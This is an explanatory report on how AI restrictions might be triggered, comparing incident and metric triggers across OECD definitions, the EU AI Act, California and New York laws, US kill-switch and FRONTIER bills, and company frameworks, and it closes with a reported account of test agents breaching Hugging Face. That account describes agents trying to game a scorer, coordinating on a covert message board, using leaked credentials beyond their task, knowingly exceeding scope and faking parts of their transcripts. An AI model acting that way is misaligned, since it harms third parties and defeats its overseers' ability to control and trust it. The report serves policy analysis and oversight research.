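# Incidents or measured trends: what should trigger restrictions on AI

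## What does it mean to trigger an AI restriction?

A trigger, in AI policy, is a condition that a government or a company sets in advance. Once the condition comes true, a duty or a restriction takes effect, such as a halt to sales or a demand for tighter security. Some triggers are events, for instance an attack that someone carries out with AI. Others are measurements, for instance a test score above a certain mark. One rule, written both ways, shows the difference:

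- Suspend deployment if a model causes unauthorised intrusion into a third party's systems.
- Suspend deployment if a model's score on a cyber test passes X.

Deploying a model means making it available to users, so either rule would take a product off the market. Both rules address the same danger, an AI system that can break into computers. The intrusion rule has an incident trigger, which is met when a discrete event occurs. The score rule has a metric trigger, which is met when a repeatedly measured quantity crosses a set value or rises faster than a set rate.

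Both rules are plausible. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that in July 2026 two leading developers and the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, each published accounts of AI agents acting without permission against real systems and people during tests. The institute alone recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs.

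### The five pieces of a trigger

A working trigger has five parts: what someone observes, where the threshold is, who decides that it has been crossed, what restriction follows, and how the restriction ends. The two rules above leave out who decides and how the restriction ends, and the score rule also leaves X blank. A drafter might complete them like this.

| Piece | Intrusion rule | Score rule |
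|---|---|---|
| What is observed | A model's entry into a computer system without the owner's permission | A model's result on a fixed set of hacking tasks |
| The line | One confirmed intrusion | 60% of the tasks solved |
| Who decides | A regulator, using the victim's evidence and the developer's logs | An outside testing body, or the developer |
| What follows | The developer withdraws the model from users | The developer withdraws the model from users |
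| How it ends | The regulator accepts that the developer has found and fixed the cause | The regulator accepts that safeguards keep users away from the hacking skill |

The threshold in the intrusion rule is fairly obvious because break-ins are counted in whole numbers, though someone still has to decide whether a model that guessed one password and then stopped has "intruded". A rule based on a score needs a cutoff, and any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. A model that solves 59% of the tasks is about as dangerous as one that solves 61%. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that most risks vary continuously, while thresholds set discrete boundaries. Thresholds also favour whatever people can measure, even where the measurement captures only part of the risk.

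Deciding who should judge whether a restriction has been triggered is awkward because the developer usually holds the logs and often runs the tests. Until February 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had a policy that would oblige it to adopt very costly safeguards, or even pause, if it reached certain capability levels. Anthropic therefore stood to lose by declaring that it had reached a level, and *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists this incentive among the company's reasons for rewriting the policy. If a model breaks into someone else's system, it helps that the system's owner is a witness outside the company, although the owner may see the break-in without being able to tell that an AI model was behind it.

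Treaty drafters tend to neglect how a treaty should end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found none with specific criteria for voiding the treaty as a whole. He distinguishes a relaxation condition, which loosens a limit, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement permanently, and he identifies a trade-off between accuracy and verifiability. Everyone can verify that an expiry date has arrived, but the date doesn't show whether the danger has passed, and developers who expect no renewal can use the wait to prepare a larger effort. A council of experts could address the danger itself, but it would face disputes with governments that weigh the risks differently. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a body founded at the start of that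 period specifies the conditions for safe development.

This problem affects the two sample rules differently. A finished model's score does not fall over time, so the suspension under the score rule has to end with a new safeguard rather than a lower score. Under the intrusion rule, a regulator who lifted the suspension after six months without an intrusion would be relying on very weak evidence that the model had become safe, because a model that nobody can use has little opportunity to break into anything.

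### If-then commitments

The most influential design for metric triggers in AI is the if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked on the idea with the testing nonprofit METR in 2023, set it out in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. A developer names a dangerous capability, X, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, and the safeguards, Y, that X would require. If a model turns out to have X, the developer delays deployment or further development until Y is ready.

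In his worked example, the tripwire is a model's ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, say above 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. He imagines someone with a college education but no deep expertise, who has perhaps $50,000 and six months. A developer whose model has this ability may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can do neither should not even keep the model.

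Karnofsky wanted people who expected dangerous capabilities within a year or two to be able to sign the same commitment as people who thought they would never arrive, since the sceptics would expect it to require little beyond the testing. He also wanted companies to learn which safeguards they needed and roughly when, and regulators to be able to adopt whatever had proved practical. Regulation mattered because he did not think voluntary promises would hold companies back from large commercial opportunities.

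A test score is only indirect evidence that a model has reached a tripwire. The ideal experiment would give novices an AI model, ask them to build and release the weapon, and compare them with a control group, but that is plainly out of the question. Researchers can substitute harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, though these take considerable time and money. In 2024 most researchers instead asked models questions about chemistry and biology, which is much cheaper. Failing such a quiz is good evidence that a model is far from the tripwire, but a model that passes may not have reached it. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, therefore proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. A model that passed one might still be harmless in the real world, but there would be no practical way left to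 check, and he argued that developers should then act as though the danger were real.

He also set a high bar for a tripwire, roughly a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. His six candidates included the ability to dramatically speed up the discovery or exploitation of valuable, previously unknown software flaws, which is close to what the score rule is meant to detect.

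Karnofsky concedes in the primer that risks that build up through many small incidents may be too hard to anticipate, and that noticing and reacting may suit them better than commitments made in advance. By the end of 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published frameworks along if-then lines. Anthropic (2026) rewrote its framework in February 2026, with Karnofsky leading the work. The rewrite turned the framework's map from capabilities to safeguards into a recommendation for the whole industry, and set public goals for Anthropic that the company describes as nonbinding.

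### Incidents, near misses, hazards and standing conditions

An incident trigger depends on what counts as an incident, and usage varies. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, drew up a vocabulary for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, and built it on the difference between actual and potential harm. In an AI incident, the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, directly or indirectly. An AI hazard could plausibly lead to an incident. A serious AI incident leads to at least one of the following:

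- the death of a person, or serious harm to the health of a person or group;
- serious and irreversible disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
- a serious violation of human rights, or a serious breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- serious harm to property, communities or the environment.

If a model breaks into a hospital's network and destroys the systems that keep its wards running, that is a serious incident. If an administrator cuts the model off before it damages anything, the hospital has had a near miss, which is an event that reveals a dangerous failure but does little or no harm. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards, along with dangers that have not yet produced a close call, such as a model running with access to passwords it does not need. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose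 AI* (2025) uses "incident" for both near misses and harmful events, and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. A law that restricts AI "after an incident" would therefore need to specify whether near misses count.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, use the term "standing condition" for an ongoing harm that is mild in most individual cases, spread across a large population, and without a clear beginning or end. Their main example is psychological harm from talking to chatbots. They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. They class this harm as already happening, so it is not a hazard in the OECD's sense. An incident trigger would either never fire or fire permanently. They propose a method from banking, where firms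 track fraud losses against a baseline and escalate when the losses exceed a set tolerance. The trigger would then be an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of the harm, which makes it a metric trigger that measures damage instead of capability.

### Capability, use and outcome

The means needed to implement a rule depend largely on what it targets. Schwab and colleagues distinguish three kinds of prohibition. A capability prohibition targets what a system can do, however people use it. A use prohibition targets a particular application or setting, whatever else the system could do. An outcome prohibition targets a harmful result, regardless of design or intent.

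For hacking, a capability prohibition might forbid the release of any model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws unaided. A model can have that skill for months before anyone uses it, so enforcing the prohibition in time requires testing the model before release. A use prohibition might forbid people to enter other people's computers with a model's help, and enforcing it means policing what people do. An outcome prohibition might hold a developer responsible whenever its model ends up inside someone else's network. A regulator learns of that outcome when someone reports it, so outcome prohibitions need incident reporting and liability rules. The score rule works like a capability prohibition, and the intrusion rule works like an outcome prohibition.

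Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions, none of which has a developer of the most advanced models. They found that prohibitions there address what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, "so enforcement waits on harm". An authority that is watching can enforce a ban on a use as soon as the misuse begins, before anyone gets hurt, so the quoted conclusion is slightly too strong. But under such a ban, the authority still cannot act just because a system has the capability.

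### False alarms, misses and response lag

A smoke detector can fail by giving a false alarm, as when burnt toast triggers it although there is no fire, or by missing a real danger, such as a smouldering sofa. Making the detector more sensitive reduces misses but adds false alarms. If it goes off too often without a fire, people eventually disable it.

A detector with neither fault can still be useless if it sounds too late. Suppose a fire blocks the stairs five minutes after it starts, and the family needs three minutes to get out once the alarm sounds. Those three minutes are the response lag, the time between the trigger firing and the response taking effect. If the alarm sounds after one minute, everyone is out by minute four. If the detector is at the far end of the house and sounds after three minutes, the family would need until minute six and is trapped. Detection time and response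 lag together must be shorter than the time the danger takes to do its damage.

Both AI rules can give false alarms and miss real dangers. The score rule gives a false alarm when a model has memorised tasks similar to those in the test but cannot hack anything new. It misses a dangerous model when the testers did not know how to draw out its best performance or gave it too few tools. To reduce misses, Karnofsky proposes a buffer, so that safeguards come into force when tests suggest that the tripwire is near, though this causes more false alarms. The intrusion rule gives a false alarm if a regulator blames the model for a human hacker's work. It misses every break-in that nobody discovers, and every model that could break into a power grid but has not yet done so.

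That last kind of miss is the main argument against relying on events. A break-in is relatively easy to see and explain because there is a victim, often with records of what happened, and legislators can understand why it matters without a theory of machine intelligence. But by then the victim has already been hacked, and the first break-in may be a large one. A developer can test a model before any customer uses it, but the difficulty comes later, when someone with money at stake disputes what the score means.

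Anthropic's experience with biological risk shows how hard such a dispute is to settle, even inside one company. Once its models passed most of the quick tests, the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not argue strongly that the risk was high either. Anthropic backed an extensive laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. It had introduced stricter safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, but said the uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking other companies or governments to act. Such studies also took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished, so a measurement careful enough to be persuasive may not give early warning.

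An event can also trigger a restriction before much harm is done. Under the World Health Organization's rules, which Gomez and colleagues take as a precedent, a country must report even a single case of smallpox. The intrusion rule is similar in that the break-in triggers it, not the damage the intruder goes on to do.

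## Which incidents and measurements trigger duties today?

Most enacted AI laws use measurements to decide which developers have duties, and incidents to decide when those developers must file a report. The measurement is usually the amount of computing used to build a model. These laws rarely let a government restrict a model because of a measurement or an incident, although several bills before the US Congress would.

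The usual measurement is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The two common thresholds are 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. A chip that sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach the higher threshold, and 100,000 such chips would need about twelve days. Developers can work out their total before training begins, so they know whether a law will cover them. But the total measures only the computation that goes into a model, and two models trained with the same amount can differ a lot in what they can do.

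### Europe and the American states

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has special rules for general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task) with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also apply the rules to a model below the threshold, and can change the threshold as training methods improve.

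Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act's definition of a serious incident is similar to the OECD's and also excludes near misses, but it counts rights violations only if they breach EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 sets reporting deadlines of two days for harm to infrastructure, five for a serious security breach (including a model copying its own weights out), ten for a death and fifteen for the other harms.

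The Act also allows restrictions. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can run its own evaluation of a model and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No score or event triggers such a request automatically, because the Commission has to decide that the step is necessary.

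California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and draws its line at 10²⁶ operations. Developers above the line must publish a report with each new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. All of them must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. There are four kinds:

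- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and a death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and a death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously hurts more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The deception item is the only one that doesn't require harm, and it excludes tests designed to provoke deception. If an AI agent copied its own weights to an outside server and hurt nobody, the items on weights and loss of control would not apply. The developer would have to report the escape only if the agent had also deceived the developer in the way the deception item describes. The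 European code of practice could require a report of the same escape within five days.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final form closely follows California's law, but gives developers 72 hours to report incidents instead of 15 days. Neither state's incident provisions give officials the power to take a model off the market. Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in spring 2026, which the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes as an effort to increase transparency and accountability in the largest models.

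### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most direct incident trigger in any of these instruments is in a bill that two members of Congress, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users or shut it down. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use that ability after a "covered incident". The bill recognises four kinds of incident, as long as they happen outside structured testing:

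- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by a system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by a system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

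The thresholds of 10 deaths and $100 million apply only to the second item, and the other three require no damage. The loss-of-control item is very broad because any unintended goal qualifies. The bill gives examples, such as a system changing its own safety restrictions or obtaining its own weights without permission, but does not limit the item to them. The sabotage item does not require the saboteur to be an AI system, so an employee blocking a shutdown instruction would seem to qualify.

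The bill uses measurements earlier, to determine who has to comply. A system is covered if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to outsiders and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If cloud prices halved and the Secretary applied the new price, a system that took $160 million of computing to develop would be valued at $80 million and drop out of coverage, though it would be just as capable as before. A model released this year earned nothing last year, so on a narrow reading of the revenue test, the newest models would be exempt during their first months on the market. The Secretary could fix this, since the bill requires the department to update the definitions every year.

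A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it. If the Secretary determined that one had occurred, the Secretary could order the company to act in proportion to the incident's "nature and immediacy", up to a complete shutdown. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If five days passed without an answer, the request would count as refused. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations.

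Turkey's Anadolu Agency reported that the government could limit access or computing power before resorting to suspension or shutdown. The requirement of proportion makes that likely, but the bill does not set a sequence of orders that officials must follow. Its list of graduated steps, from slowing a system down to switching users to an earlier version, appears in the part about what companies must be able to do, and the Secretary need only "consider" requiring them when writing the rules.

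Those graduated steps are meant for cases with credible evidence that an incident might happen. The emergency power is narrower, because it requires an incident that has already occurred. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes it more broadly, as a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". But under the bill's wording, a test showing that a model could black out a city would not be enough for an order. The bill also sets no expiry date for an order and no criteria for lifting one, so it lacks the last of the five pieces of a trigger.

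The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee as of 26 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January. If it doesn't pass by then, he will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

### The FRONTIER Act

H.R. 9925, introduced on the same day by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, is much longer and relies more on measurement. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. (The sponsors' text prints this as "10✖26", which would be 260 operations, or roughly every computer program ever written. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) has the intended number.) Duties then grow with the size of the company,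 measured over the preceding 36 months:

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; annual audit; register with the government |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

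Officials could raise these thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. That rule makes sense if the worry is that ordinary companies will eventually cross 10²⁶ as computing gets cheaper, but it works poorly if better training methods let someone build an equally dangerous model with 10²⁵. The European Commission can adjust its threshold in either direction and can also add individual models.

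The bill's list of critical safety incidents is nearly the same as California's, but it drops the requirement that someone be hurt before theft of a model's weights or loss of control counts. The incident in which an agent copied itself to an outside server would be reportable even without injury or deception. The developer would have 72 hours to report an incident once it had enough facts to reasonably believe the incident had occurred, and 24 hours to tell law enforcement if the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that an earlier draft allowed 15 days. After an incident, the government could also order a new assessment of a very large developer.

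Restrictions would depend on a finding by the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or limit the development, release or internal use of a model found to present an "imminent catastrophic risk". An incident or a test result could support that finding, but neither would be necessary or sufficient. An outside verifier who reached the same conclusion about a very large developer's model would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. Of the American bills discussed here, only this one has an emergency power that could be used in response to an event or a measurement.

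The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. On a literal reading, the Secretary would need evidence that the risk is present, but the disaster itself could be some way off. A court might well require more because of the word "imminent".

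Unlike the Kill Switch Act, the FRONTIER Act specifies how restrictions end. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, renewable only on a fresh finding. Each order would have to include the conditions for lifting it. According to a summary from Trahan's office, the Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one, and violations could cost $10 million a day. The summary also says no federal official could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk by any other route. If Congress passed both bills as they stand, it would have to decide what power the Department of Homeland Security would keep.

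LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the bill was referred on 23 July to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology. As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois measures as its targets. On 19 November, Trahan outlined a revision that would override only weaker state laws. A week later, Broadband Breakfast found no bill text for the revision.

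### Pauses, bans and compulsory tests

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would pause the development of advanced AI as soon as it became law, without waiting for an incident or an official's finding. The pause would end once a new federal department had written safety rules. A measurement would be needed only to separate "advanced" systems from the rest, and *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' one-page summary, gives no figure for this.

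The permanent ban depends instead on what a system can do. The one-page summary defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' release introducing the bill, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, makes the first criterion stricter by requiring that the AI exceed human performance across most domains.

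The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. Deceiving a human is much easier than overthrowing a government, so the precursor list could matter more than the definition of superintelligence. Whoever writes the tests for these capability triggers will decide which AI systems the ban covers.

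The bill's penalties include up to 20 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won majorities in Congress in November, and the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that they will press for AI safety legislation under a divided government. It also mentions another proposed restriction triggered by a capability, Representative Ro Khanna's plan to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement (AI that designs more capable AI) until federal safeguards exist.

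An older Senate bill, S. 2938, from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Department of Energy test any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers would have to submit their models before putting them on the market. Fines start at $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The amount of computing determines which developers enter the testing programme, but the bill also defines an "adverse AI incident". According to CongressDocket, an unofficial bill tracker, the definition covers attempts as well as completed events, and includes scheming by a model and threats to critical infrastructure.

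### Company frameworks

Developers' own frameworks mostly use if-then triggers based on metrics. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) tracks three areas of danger, each with two thresholds: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. In hacking, a model reaches "High" if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Safeguards must then apply during development too, and the framework calls for halting further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards good enough for that level.

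These thresholds describe abilities in words. Test scores are evidence that a model has reached them, and an internal advisory group weighs the evidence before OpenAI's leadership decides. OpenAI also allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a system of High capability without comparable safeguards, even if the measurements of OpenAI's own model had not changed.

Anthropic's policy used to have a similar form. For instance, a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction required stronger protection against theft and misuse. Since rewriting the policy in February 2026, Anthropic only recommends such rules to the industry.

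California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and breaking a promise in one can lead to a fine of up to $1 million. If a company writes "we will stop at this capability," the state can therefore enforce that promise as a metric trigger. The company can still change the promise if it publishes the change and its reasons, and a court would probably have little to enforce if the company calls a goal nonbinding.

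### What the triggers actually trigger

The main instruments stood as follows in late November 2026.

| Instrument | Status | What triggers it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models | Training above 10²⁵ operations | Testing, risk reduction and security |
| | | Serious incident | Report without undue delay |
| | | Commission judges a restriction necessary | Request to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
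| California SB 53 | In force | Training above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Published reports; a framework the developer must follow |
| | | Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Computing and revenue, much as in California | Published framework |
| | | Critical safety incident | Report within 72 hours |
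| Illinois SB 315 | Passed by legislators in spring 2026 | Developing one of the largest models | Transparency and accountability duties |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In House committee | $100 million of computing and $500 million revenue | Must be able to shut the system down |
| | | Covered incident | Report within 15 days; possible emergency order |
| FRONTIER Act | In House committees; revision outlined | Training above 10²⁶ operations, then revenue and spending | Reports, audits, outside verification |
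| | | Critical safety incident | Report within 72 hours |
| | | Finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Suspension or restriction |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in both houses | Enactment | Pause on advanced AI until rules exist |
| | | Superintelligence or its precursors | Ban |
| S. 2938 | Senate bill | Training above 10²⁶ operations | Federal testing before sale |
| OpenAI framework (2025 version) | Company policy | High or Critical capability | Safeguards before release; possible halt to development |
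| Anthropic policy | Company policy, largely nonbinding | Capability levels | Recommended safeguards |

Measurements decide who is covered in nearly every law and bill here, and almost all of these measure size, whether in operations, dollars of computing, revenue or spending. Texts that define incidents in detail require them to be reported. Some proposals would also require reports about capabilities. Under the FRONTIER Act, an outside verifier who learned of a new capability that undermined an earlier assessment would have seven days to file a new report. Senator Maria Cantwell's policy framework, as Crowell & Moring describe it, would go further and require a dangerous hacking capability to be reported in the same way as an incident.

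The claim that few instruments let incidents or measurements trigger a restriction is true of enacted law but not of the bills. California and New York require reports after an incident but let the model keep running. The European Commission can restrict a model at its discretion. All four federal bills in the table would allow or impose some restriction, but on different grounds. Under the Kill Switch Act, there would have to be an incident. Sanders and Casar would ban a capability, and Hawley and Blumenthal would hold back a model because of its size until the government had tested it. The FRONTIER Act would leave the grounds to the Secretary's judgement.

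That judgement also matters in the Kill Switch Act. After a covered incident, the Secretary "may" issue an order restricting a model, but the bill does not require one. This is much weaker than the sample rule, which suspends a model after one confirmed intrusion. A Secretary who doubted the evidence or disliked the politics could receive the report on day 15 and issue no order.

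## How clear were the first serious incidents?

Before an official can restrict a model because of an incident, someone has to establish what happened. The best documented case so far is probably the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators had records from both the attacker's side and the victim's, including more than a thousand transcripts of what the AI agents wrote as they worked, but people still disagree about whether an AI escaped its developer's control, the developer secured its systems badly, or the AI more or less did what its test asked.

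### The Hugging Face breach

In early July OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also offers to customers. The other was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The test, ExploitGym, gives an AI agent (a model that can take actions on a computer) a program with a known flaw, which it has to use to retrieve a "flag", a string of characters that proves it got in. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests to measure the models' full ability. It relied on isolated environments to keep the agents off the internet and away from each other.

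OpenAI then invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, which also studies AI risk, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the instructions told each agent to use only the flaw named in its task and said that any other approach would fail. Many of the tasks were impossible, since a flaw in a program doesn't always give an attacker a way in. The test's designers estimated the share at 30 to 40%, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

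On 8 July an agent with an impossible task noticed that many agents were installing software through the same internal service, and that it could leave messages there. Other agents found the messages and replied. Of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 eventually used this improvised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 93% of the tasks that came up on the board were among the 198 unsolved ones.

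On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. The next morning the same agent extracted private data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of other agents dropped their own projects to join in. About 700 took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents in the incident ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's report gives a long list of what they reached, including:

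- 41 of the production workers that process users' datasets, on which the agents ran their own commands;
- full control of at least one production machine;
- administrator-level access to a connected cluster of machines;
- four private code repositories, which they downloaded;
- credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and staff messaging.

The agents went from their first command on one worker to administrative access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. They did relatively little with that access. According to Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they opened was five datasets apparently linked to ExploitGym or a similar test. One agent altered a private code repository and proposed the change for adoption, but the change never reached Hugging Face's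 live product.

Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July without knowing whose they were. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack that an autonomous AI system had run from start to finish. The company could not tell whether the attacker had bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or downloaded an open-weight model. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still attributed the breach to an unidentified attacker.

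OpenAI made the connection that same day, partly by accident. Agents had gone on to attack OpenAI's own research systems, which set off an alert on 19 July. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

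### What were the agents trying to do?

The agents' "motive" here means the purposes that appear in the reasoning they wrote while working. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They did not submit it because they believed a second AI model would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained the flag the wrong way. The whole attack was an attempt to get around this check, but OpenAI was not running one, and an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had.

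Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, and less to steal answers. They had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and the solutions or records for about 30%. The researchers had no time to check these labels closely, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

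Hugging Face's timeline and OpenAI's report both describe the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. The agents were trying to cheat on a test whether they were after the solutions or the marking method, but the disagreement about their aim matters for prevention. Keeping the answers off the internet would discourage an agent looking for answers, but it would do nothing about one trying to find out how it will be marked.

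The agents also recognised that they were exceeding their task. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts occasionally changed what agents did. One agent refused to take part, and another gave up a plan to email a real researcher from a hacked account after a fellow agent vetoed it as social engineering. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

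### What the investigation left open

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and answered seven agreed questions. Those questions did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. OpenAI reported that the research model had sometimes earned rewards in training for cheating and for probing systems it was not supposed to touch. It also found that such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the model, but no outsider has confirmed either finding.

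The evidence has gaps too. The investigators could not question or rerun the research model because OpenAI had locked it away. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens (short pieces of text) long, far too much for three people to read in a week, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part. It tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Agents had also faked parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts. The fakes the investigators found were all small, obvious trials, but a skilful fake would have been harder to find.

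Nobody has explained why the attack slowed. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the analysis identified as the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably shut them down. Hugging Face did not shut out the remaining agents until the following day, so it is unclear how far the attack would have gone if the full group had kept running.

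### Three readings of the same breach

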